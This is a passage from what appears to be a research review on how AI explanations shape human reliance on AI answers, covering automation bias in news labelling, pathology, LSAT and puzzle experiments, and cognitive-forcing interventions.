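Workers who saw the longer explanations changed their answers far more often. In this table, "right" and "wrong" again mean by the reference label:

| | One sentence | Three points |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer | 14 of 186 (8%) | 37 of 186 (20%) |
| Switched to the AI's label after first disagreeing | 10 of 68 (15%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 4 of 31 (13%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |
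| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 5 of 23 (22%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Right answers before and after | 79 and 79 | 94 and 94 |

In Wang and colleagues' full model, the odds of changing an answer were about three times as high with the longer explanations (odds ratio 3.23, 95% confidence interval 1.47 to 7.11). The model adjusts for factors such as the worker's initial confidence and whether they already agreed with the AI.

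Yet neither group became more accurate. Workers gained five right answers and lost five with short explanations, and gained 14 and lost 14 with long ones. With the longer explanations, the share of mistakes that workers corrected was about 30 percentage points higher, and the share of right answers they gave up was higher by the same amount. If three points of reasoning had helped people judge whether the AI was right, we would expect the first share to rise much more than the second.

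The final agreement gap was about 25 points in both groups, but workers who saw short explanations had started with a gap of 21 points, and those who saw long ones had started with a gap of 9. A researcher with only the final answers would have concluded that length made no difference. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in final agreement with the AI until they adjusted for initial agreement, which gave an odds ratio of 3.29.

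The effect of length is estimated from 51 changed answers, so its size is very uncertain, but it stayed significant whichever single article was left out. Leaving out the eight articles whose AI label differed between the two versions hardly changed the result (odds ratio 2.94).

A bigger problem is that the experiment had no group that saw only the label, so it can't show whether a one-sentence explanation has any effect. It also can't show why the longer explanation worked. The longer explanation may have offered better reasons or just looked more thorough. Workers might also have thought harder about the snippet because there was more to read, but on average they spent only 16 seconds longer on the second judgement, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

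A related trial has the control group that this experiment lacks. In *Plausibility Machines*, Wessel, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) asked 504 US adults to rate the bias of a news article twice. Between the ratings, participants read an explanation of the article's bias written by a language model or a person, except for the control group, which read none. Explanations changed the ratings significantly compared with the control group, so being asked a second time can't fully explain the change.

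Only the model's explanations significantly raised how much bias readers perceived. Readers generally moved closer to expert ratings after an explanation, but on articles with little or no bias, those who read the model's explanations moved further away. Wessel and colleagues describe this as a pattern in the data rather than a statistically tested result. Their explanation is that a language model asked to identify bias will find some, however little there is. The readers weren't told who had written the explanations, so deference to a machine can hardly account for the effect, which looks more like ordinary persuasion by a plausible text.

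### More confident and more consistent

In the news experiment, workers' confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on the seven-point scale, even though their accuracy didn't change. Confidence rose by 0.46 points when the AI matched the reference and by 0.45 when it didn't. Explanation length made no significant difference here.

Some of this extra confidence was reasonable. Workers' unaided answers were right 55% of the time when the AI agreed with them and 33% of the time when it didn't, so agreement was weak evidence that an answer was right. Rereading the text might also have made workers more confident, even without the AI. But AI labels that contradicted the reference reassured workers just as much as labels that matched it, which is a concern for any project that uses annotators' confidence to decide which labels to check.

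The workers also agreed with one another more, as Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.28. A manager who only compared annotators would have mistaken this for higher accuracy.

### Politics, news reading and experience with AI

Wang and colleagues also found no clear evidence that some groups of workers were easier to sway than others. Republicans and independents were about as likely to change their answers as Democrats. Regular news readers didn't differ significantly from other workers. Workers who had used AI for labelling before seemed slightly more willing to change, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.094).

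These null results are weaker than they may sound. Only 21 of the 124 workers were Republicans, and the confidence interval for their odds of changing an answer runs from about a third to nearly three times those of Democrats. The model also measured only overall switching, so it could show no difference even if Democrats resisted the label Left and Republicans resisted the label Right. Wang and colleagues asked about experience with AI but not about trust in it, which might well matter more.

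### Pathologists estimating percentages

The news workers were non-experts who had to choose one of three labels. In the tumour-cell study by Rosbach and colleagues, the participants were professionals who gave a number, so their answers could lie partway between their own view and the AI's.

Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells, which matters because some genetic tests need a minimum percentage to be reliable. If a pathologist overestimates it, a laboratory may run the test on an unsuitable sample and trust a false negative.

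The reference values came from public datasets in which annotators had marked individual cells and at least one expert pathologist had checked the annotations. A percentage calculated from marked cells can be wrong, but it describes the image itself, whereas the news labels described the outlet.

The AI was a real cell-detection model that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), shows the screen that participants used. The screen gave the AI's percentage, marked the cells the model had detected, and displayed a typical cell the AI had classed as tumour and another it had classed as non-tumour. Everyone saw this explanation along with the AI's percentage, so its separate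 effect is unknown here too.

Unlike the news workers, the pathologists ended up closer to the truth. Their average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points when they worked alone to about 12.0 with the AI, though some of this improvement may be due to practice.

One reason for the difference may be that people can average numbers but not labels. Suppose the true share is 40%, the pathologist first says 30% and the AI says 55%. The average, 42.5%, is closer to the truth than either estimate. When two estimates err in opposite directions, averaging them cancels part of the error, even if the AI is no more accurate than the person. People can't average Left and Right in this way, because Center is a separate claim about the article.

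### How strongly the AI pulled on the estimates

For numerical estimates, the natural equivalent of the agreement gap would compare the final estimates' average distance from the AI's figure with their average distance from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues report only the distance from the truth. They measured the AI's influence with a regression that predicts the final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's figure. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44.

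The weights depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the AI was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, its figure got a weight of 0.74 and the first estimate got 0.26. When the AI was further from the truth, the weights were 0.30 and 0.64. The pathologists seem to have told good advice from bad fairly well, though not well enough to ignore the bad advice.

People may seem better at recognising good advice than they are, because an unusually inaccurate first estimate is likely to be followed by a more accurate one. For example, a pathologist might first say 20% for an image whose true value is 50%, when the AI's estimate is 48%. A fresh estimate two weeks later would probably be closer to 50%, and therefore closer to the AI's figure, even if the pathologist never looked at that figure.

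The same problem affects the overall weight of 0.44. The AI's estimates and the pathologists' second estimates both track the truth to some degree, so they would be related even if the AI had no influence. The AI's actual influence was therefore probably weaker than 0.44. A comparison group that made both sets of estimates without the AI would have shown how much weaker.

### When the AI overturned a correct judgement

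To count cases of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. That threshold is the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the pathologist crossed that line to join the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, which gives the automation bias rate of about 7%. So the pathologists' average error went down, yet when they reversed a judgement to side with the AI, they were wrong more often than right. (These figures leave out anyone who crossed the line against the AI's advice, so they don't give overall accuracy at the 25% mark.)

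As a share of all answers, 7% is a little higher than the 4% to 5% in the news experiment. But both rates depend on how often the person was right and the AI wrong. The pathology papers don't report that number, so we can't tell whether the experts yielded to the AI more easily than the workers did.

The final estimates in the 38 cases were off by 23.6 percentage points on average, so most of these cases were probably more serious than a move from 26% to 24%, which can cross a threshold but hardly counts as a bias. The pathologists also relied on the AI more in these cases. Using the version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues measured their reliance at 0.62, compared with 0.51 across all the estimates.

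### Time pressure, experience and confidence

The pathologists judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown, and the weight they gave the AI's figure rose from 0.41 without it to 0.48 with it. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to cause more automation bias, but there were 19 overturned judgements in each condition. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points against 19.4. They take this as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely.

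More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands of experience, and reliance fell by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale with each step up. Their statistical model therefore predicts a difference of 0.18 between people with under 5 years of experience and people with over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the estimate for beginners is mostly an extrapolation.

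Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimate relied on the AI slightly less, though this result was borderline significant (p = 0.050). Those who were more confident in their final estimate had relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI may lead people to follow it, but people could just as well have felt more confident because they had moved towards the AI's figure.

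The reliance scale also makes these findings harder to interpret because it ignores the direction of a change. If less experienced pathologists gave less consistent estimates from one session to the next, they would score higher on reliance without paying more attention to the AI. Low reliance isn't always good, because the AI was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate in 297 of the 560 cases, and an expert who disregarded it in those cases missed a chance to improve.

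## How much does an explanation add to the AI's bare answer?

The news workers and the pathologists never saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so measuring what the explanation adds requires other experiments, in which a comparison group saw only the answer.

An explanation can affect accuracy in two ways. It can persuade people to accept a correct answer they would otherwise have turned down, and it can change how often they put a wrong one right. The quantities from the agreement-gap formula show how the two combine:

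Change in accuracy = *a* × (change in *s*) + (1 − *a*) × (change in *c*)

Here *a* is again the AI's accuracy, while *s* and *c* are how often people give the right answer when the AI is right and when it is wrong. If an explanation raises acceptance of the AI's answers by 5 percentage points in a two-label task, whether those answers are right or wrong, people's accuracy rises by 3 points when the AI is right 80% of the time and doesn't change when it is right half the time. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether an explanation informed people or just made them more compliant.

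### When people and the AI are about equally accurate

Early experiments often seemed to show that explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed eight of them in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and concluded that in every case the AI would have done better without the human. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people copy it more often will raise their scores.

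Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 completed the task in each condition. Some judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In the review tasks, the AI was right 84% of the time and workers earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI.

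The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. Software chose these in some conditions, and a researcher chose them in others. For the LSAT, the explanations were arguments of at most two sentences, adapted from a preparation book or written in the same style.

In the beer task, people working alone were 82% accurate. Showing them the AI's answer and confidence score raised this to 89%, which was also higher than the AI's accuracy alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer gave 88%, not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either, and the researcher's highlights did no better than the software's.

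The flat totals combine changes in opposite directions. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but it made them less accurate on the beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, people's accuracy when the AI was wrong rose by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were easy to notice, so workers learned to trust it less. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

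They also tried using explanations to warn people about likely errors. When the AI's confidence was low, an "adaptive" version also highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with the AI less on those items, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. One difficulty is that low confidence was only a weak sign of error. The AI was still right about 18 of the 25 reviews in each set that received this treatment, so someone who rejected all 25 answers would have rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

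This is a demanding test because the comparison group saw a confidence score, which already gave people a reason to doubt some answers and left less for an explanation to add. Unlike most annotators, the workers also learned after every item whether they were right, so they could discover how reliable the AI was.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that the AI's prediction made people more accurate on two real datasets, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. The researchers argue that neither a small sample nor a ceiling on performance accounts for the lack of a difference, since nearly everyone scored above chance but well below perfect.

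Explanations can improve accuracy without reducing automation bias. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce the errors people made by relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. Yet people finished faster and were often more accurate. Accuracy can rise along with these errors if people who see an explanation accept many more correct answers and a few more wrong ones.

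### ChatGPT's explanations of sponsored posts

In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) had eleven volunteers decide whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Some read only the captions, while others also saw key words and a short explanation from GPT-3.5, such as a note that the post included a discount code for a fashion brand.

The volunteers never saw GPT's label, though they could often have guessed it, so this experiment can't separate the label's effect from the explanation's. The majority's label matched GPT's on 85.5% of posts without explanations and on 90.5% with them. Among the four people who labelled the posts both ways, agreement with GPT rose from 78.5% to 87.0%, though they may have remembered some of the posts.

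It's unclear whether the volunteers also became more accurate. Most of the posts had no reliable reference label, so Bertaglia and colleagues measured accuracy only on posts that openly carried a tag such as #ad. Volunteers recognised 90.6% of these without explanations and 93.8% with them, which is consistent with a difference of one post in 32.

The researchers had also told GPT to prefer "sponsored" when it was uncertain, because they wanted to catch hidden advertising. The share of posts that volunteers labelled sponsored rose from 54.6% to 59.8%. This may be because the explanations revealed advertising that people had missed, or because they passed on the preference set in the prompt.

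### Logic questions

The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. The researchers gave 80 university students ten difficult LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Each student belonged to one of four groups of 20:

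| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the model's explanations, students followed more of the AI's correct answers, which added 16 points to their accuracy, and corrected more of its errors, which added another 8. Two-thirds of the benefit therefore came from reducing under-reliance. Students who saw only the AI's answer rejected more than a third of its correct answers and scored well below the 60% they would have got by always copying it.

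Students who saw the model's explanations also had little or no agreement gap. They gave the reference answer on 47.5% of the AI's errors, so they followed the AI on at most 52.5% of them. With an AI that is wrong 40% of the time, the gap is at most 2 points. For students who saw only the answer, it could have been as high as 18 points. The exact figure is unknown because the paper doesn't report how often they chose the AI's wrong answer rather than another wrong option.

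The effect is large, but the experiment was small. Each percentage in the column for wrong AI answers comes from 80 responses, so the improvement from 27.5% to 47.5% means 16 more correct responses. Nobody answered the questions without AI, so we can't check whether one group was already better at logic. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, which may be a copying mistake. The separate comparisons of accuracy between groups still strongly favour the model's explanations (p < 0.001), but the evidence on error correction is less certain than it looks.

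The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had found no significant benefit from them on the LSAT. Here, accuracy rose by 7 points with these explanations and by 24 points with ChatGPT-5's. But the experts had to fit each argument into two sentences, and in Bansal and colleagues' experiment they had to write one for every option, including the wrong ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether language models explain logic better than an expert with more space could.

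### Visual puzzles

In the same paper, explanations did much less for people solving visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and participants had to work out the rule and choose the panel that completed the grid. The researchers told 27 master's students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, or a heatmap from a specialised image model.

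Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's choice appeared, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Confidence on a five-point scale went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's choice and rose only after the explanation, to 3.81.

Students were no more accurate after seeing the explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right, they chose the correct panel 64.8% of the time before the explanation and 62.0% after it. When it was wrong, the figure was 33.7% both times. The researchers found no significant difference between the two cases, but with so few students they could have missed a moderate one.

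They then split 100 students into five groups, one without AI and four that saw the AI's answer together with any explanation. The group without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the other four solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who saw Claude's explanations followed 84.2% of its correct answers but corrected only 16.2% of its errors. The effect of the explanations is harder to isolate here than in the LSAT comparison because the group that saw answers without explanations got them from both models.

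### How explanations can help with one task and not the other

The two results are compatible because an explanation can make people more confident just by giving them a reason for an answer, but it can make them more accurate only if it helps them work out whether that answer is right.

An LSAT question and its explanation are both short texts, so a careful reader can notice if the explanation assumes something the passage never states. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn a sentence about how the shapes change into a picture, then compare it with the grid. The researchers suggest that this translation takes extra mental effort. A student who skips it still has a sensible-sounding reason for the answer, which might explain the small rise in confidence.

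The explanations also came from different models, ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT questions and the older Claude model for the puzzles, so explanation quality may matter as much as the subject. The three-step procedure might also have hidden some benefit, because students decided what to do about the AI's answer before they saw the reasons for it. But the procedure can't fully explain the lack of benefit, since explanations made no significant difference when students saw everything at once. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't isolate any of these causes.

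### Predictions about students and incomes

Good written explanations don't help much if the reader has little to check them against. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, either whether a school student passed a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. A quarter saw only that, and the rest also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

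The three prompts sometimes produced different predictions for the same person, so the researchers kept only cases where all three predictions matched. The reference labels were unusually reliable because they recorded people's actual grades and incomes.

Explanations made people follow the AI more. The increase was statistically significant for the neutral style (p = 0.03) but not for the persuasive one, and it seemed to shrink when the writing was extremely persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44).

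People who saw only GPT-4o's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to trust it. This difference was smaller among people who read explanations, and much of their extra reliance was on predictions that were wrong. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and didn't report a significance test for it, so the result is tentative.

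The flat accuracy is also less conclusive than it seems. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If explanations had made people accept 5 points more of its predictions, whether or not they were correct, accuracy should have risen by about 2 points. An experiment with 80 people in each group could easily miss a change that small. The results fit a modest increase in blind compliance about as well as a loss of judgement.

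There was no sign that persuasive writing helped. With the bare prediction, 24 of 80 people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 25 of 80 with neutral explanations and 18 and 19 with the two persuasive styles. The lower numbers for the persuasive styles could be due to chance. People also took much longer to decide after reading the most persuasive explanations, even though timing started only once the full text was on the screen.

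The parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a chart that supposedly showed how biased the AI was but gave no reasons for its individual answers. The researchers had generated the chart from random numbers. It made no significant difference to how often participants agreed with the AI (56.6% with the chart, 58.9% without). Because the researchers made the AI correct in exactly half of the cases, these rates and participants' reported accuracy can be used to calculate how often they followed it when it was right and when it was wrong. Without the chart, they followed it about 68% of the time when it was right and 49% when it was wrong. With the chart, the figures were about 66% and 47%.

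If the chart had any effect, it seems to have made people very slightly more reluctant to follow any advice. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall in agreement of about 6.6 points to a rise of about 2.1. The chart had no connection to whether a recommendation was correct, so it couldn't have helped people separate good advice from bad. We can learn little from this null result about explanations that give reasons.

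### Screening proposals for new projects

Evaluators of new projects often have no definite answer to check their judgements against. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 proposals submitted to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. The evaluators worked either without AI, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, or with such a recommendation plus a written rationale. They made 3,002 decisions.

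The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, but these evaluators made no better decisions than those who saw only the recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the difference appeared on subjective criteria, where the AI's rationale is hardest to prove wrong. On those criteria, evaluators followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than recommendations without one.

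Accounts of the experiment differ on whether explained recommendations helped evaluators. In the 2025 conference paper, evaluators did better with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes what appears to be a later version, in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In that version, explanations made evaluators especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, including proposals that an expert panel thought should go forward. A new analysis or a different measure of quality could account for the change. In both versions, adding explanations made evaluators follow the AI more often without improving their decisions.

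The bare recommendation may still have had the larger influence. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post from Okoone, gives second-hand figures of roughly 75% agreement with the AI in both groups that saw its advice, against 54% among evaluators who didn't. If those figures are right, the explanations changed which recommendations people accepted more than they raised overall agreement. An average agreement rate would not show that change, which matters here because rejected proposals usually aren't reviewed again.

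The ground truth is also weakest in this setting, because it was the expert panel's judgement about which ideas deserved further consideration, made before anyone knew which projects would succeed. An evaluator who follows the AI against the panel is counted as wrong, but the panel may sometimes have been wrong.

### Why the results differ

Many studies taken together don't show a general benefit either. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, which found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the AI's prediction alone does. Most of that research predates written explanations from modern language models, so the average result may not apply to them.

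*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists seven earlier experiments in which explanations improved performance, eleven in which they didn't, and five in which the human and AI together outperformed either alone. This tally gives small studies the same weight as large ones. The paper also casts doubt on the seven improvements, because people in those experiments still did worse than the AI and may simply have copied it more.

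Some of the disagreement comes from how people treat the bare answer. The LSAT students rejected many correct answers, so an explanation could help a lot. In the beer task, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were already 89% accurate. An explanation that persuades people to trust the AI more will look useful if they trusted it too little, and harmful if they were already following its mistakes.

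How easily people can check the explanation probably matters too. *Explanations Reduce Overreliance* (2022) argues that many experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. People then have little reason to check and may just accept the answer. If so, explanations should help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to verify. The LSAT result fits this if a flaw in an argument is easier to recognise than to find unaided. However, the paper gives reading comprehension as an example of a task where checking takes as much effort as answering, and LSAT questions aren't very different from reading comprehension.

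The results are more worrying when readers can't work out the right answer from what is on the screen. For example, they can't tell from a table of facts about a student whether the student passed, or from a proposal whether the project will work. They can judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable, but a wrong answer can come with a reasonable explanation. The longer explanations in the news experiment similarly moved workers towards the AI's right and wrong labels by about the same amount. A study of skin lesions described by Digital Health Insights (2026) suggests that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good.

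Whether people can check an explanation doesn't account for all the results, because Bansal and colleagues' workers could check the LSAT explanations they saw and still did worse when the AI was wrong. The ChatGPT-5 experiment is the clearest case of an explanation helping people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, but its main comparison involves only 40 students and ten questions.

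## Why do explanations make wrong answers convincing, and when do they expose them?

An annotator who reads an AI's reasons for labelling a Center snippet Right may accept the wrong label through several mechanisms, possibly together. Each makes a prediction that an experiment could prove wrong:

- The annotator may have anchored on the AI's label, starting from the first answer they saw and moving too little from it. If so, people who see the AI's answer first should follow more of its errors than people who have already chosen their own. Anchoring needs only the label, so it doesn't explain why adding reasons would make things worse.
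- The annotator may have taken the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the AI is competent. In that case, an explanation with no useful content should win about as much agreement as a good one.
- The explanation may have pointed only to the evidence for Right, so that the annotator never looked for signs of neutrality. Adding the case against the label should then help people reject wrong labels without losing many right ones.
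- The annotator may have been saving effort. People should then accept fewer errors when accuracy pays better or when checking gets easier.
- The annotator may have learned something true about the text. Explanations that teach people something should make them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, developed the idea about effort into a cost-benefit account. A person can solve the task alone, use the explanation to check the AI, or accept its answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but sometimes gives a wrong answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking take much less effort than solving the task alone. If the task is easy, people can spot the errors without an explanation.

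They tested this with 731 online participants in five studies. Most had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the drawn route went through a wall. A third group got the route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace on the maze.

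The paper reports the differences as model coefficients, which appear to be log odds. Converted to odds ratios, the main results are:

| Maze size | Comparison | Odds ratio for accepting a wrong exit | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | No route vs drawn route | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| 25 × 25 | No route vs drawn route | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| 50 × 50 | No route vs drawn route | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
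| 50 × 50 | Written vs drawn route | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| 50 × 50 | 1-cent vs 50-cent bonus | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

The drawn route clearly helped in the largest mazes, as the account predicts. For the smallest mazes, the interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction, although the paper treats the explanation as making no difference there.

The bonus result is easy to understand. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, a participant who catches every error earns an average of 0.2 cents more per maze with the small bonus and 10 cents more with the large one. Each participant worked under both bonuses, so the difference was also easy to notice.

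In another study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI's mistakes even more obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the participants who saw this accepted a wrong exit, but there were only 15 of them. In the last study, participants could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route than for a written one, which suggests they valued saving effort.

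These results warrant some caution because the researchers recruited the written-directions group later, so the comparison between written and drawn routes wasn't properly randomised. More importantly, every wrong answer came with an explanation that revealed the mistake, which real systems can't guarantee.

Before the maze experiments, the same researchers began two preregistered studies using a task closer to text annotation, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the AI's answer highlighted. They saw no large effect and stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants. They suspect that the harder version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was still easy to skim. They may be right, but the best evidence for the account still comes from the maze task, where an error is a path that runs into a wall.

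### Errors a reader can and can't see

Whether a written explanation exposes a mistake depends on what the reader can check. Suppose a shop has 14 boxes of 12 pencils and 30 of the pencils are broken. An AI says that 128 are usable, because "14 × 12 = 158, and 158 − 30 = 128". A reader who multiplies 14 by 12 gets 168, so the right answer is 138. The reader might have accepted 128 without an explanation, but the explanation shows that the multiplication is wrong.

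Suppose the question is which of two bridges opened first. The AI answers "the north bridge, because it opened in 1931 and the south bridge opened in 1937". If the north bridge opened in 1939, the answer is wrong, but the reasoning is valid. Reading the explanation more carefully won't help a reader who doesn't know the date. Careful reading may even make the answer more convincing, because precise dates look like the result of research.

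Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar difference between mathematics and factual questions. They rewrote explanations from three small language models without changing the answers, then had other language models judge whether each answer was right. Their score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to answers that were easy and hard to judge without the explanation. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

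Adding new information to the explanations improved the score. Simpler wording and numbered steps didn't reliably help, and on school arithmetic problems they lowered it by 0.02 to 0.08. For mathematics, comparing each explanation with the model's other attempts at the problem and pointing out disagreements raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. That method didn't work consistently for factual questions, but the score on those rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten explanation flagged the doubtful ones.

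An explanation can be easy to read without making the answer easier to check, which complicates the cost-benefit account. But language models don't get bored or tired, so their judgements can't show whether simpler wording saves people effort. Zhu and colleagues also had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them, which gives no sign that the explanations helped.

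### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, leaves the explanation unchanged but makes it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions. In one, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

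The 199 online workers in the analysis looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. These are the results for that first choice:

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
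| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing substantially reduced over-reliance. By the earlier formula, the agreement gap fell from about 14 percentage points to about 5. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also rejected more correct suggestions. The figures imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. When the AI was wrong, people using it with cognitive forcing still did far worse than people working without the AI.

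People rated the forced versions more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but these differences were not significant. When the AI was wrong, people did worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, which is a problem for anyone who chooses an interface by asking users which they prefer.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought, and conclude that cognitive forcing mainly benefited those who scored high on it. On the whole task, including the replacement, the high scorers' accuracy on the AI's errors rose from 2% to 11%, while the low scorers' rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But in choosing the ingredient to remove, the two groups improved by similar amounts, the high scorers from 8% to 29% and the low scorers from 9% to 26%.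 The paper reports separate tests for each group but no test of whether the benefits differed, so the evidence for unequal benefits is fairly weak. The high scorers trusted and liked the forced versions significantly less than the ordinary ones.

The experiment provides little evidence about anchoring. Answering first should weaken the anchor, but waiting or having to click might too, and the three versions didn't differ significantly. All three also give people time to think. The experiment also can't show what the explanations contributed, because everyone who got AI help saw one.

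### Does the order matter with language models?

More recent work with language models has found mixed results. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which withholding the model's direct answer reduced over-reliance. However, it often slowed people down and didn't reliably make them better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, much as in the meal experiment. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes cognitive forcing as effective for one-off decisions, but reports no known test of whether it protects people from manipulation over a longer conversation with an AI.

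*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied when people could use a language model while writing an essay. People who worked alone first benefited from extra time, but those who had the model only early on wrote hardly better essays with enough time than with too little. They may have anchored on the model's early ideas, but the difference could also arise because people who start alone do more of their own thinking. Because an essay has no single right answer, we can't tell how many of the model's errors people adopted.

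People can also anchor on their own first answer. In the visual puzzles from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, students' odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence in their unaided answer (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would students sensibly changing only the answers they were unsure about.

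### Reasons for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested one-sided argument more directly. They gave high-school graduates difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each group:

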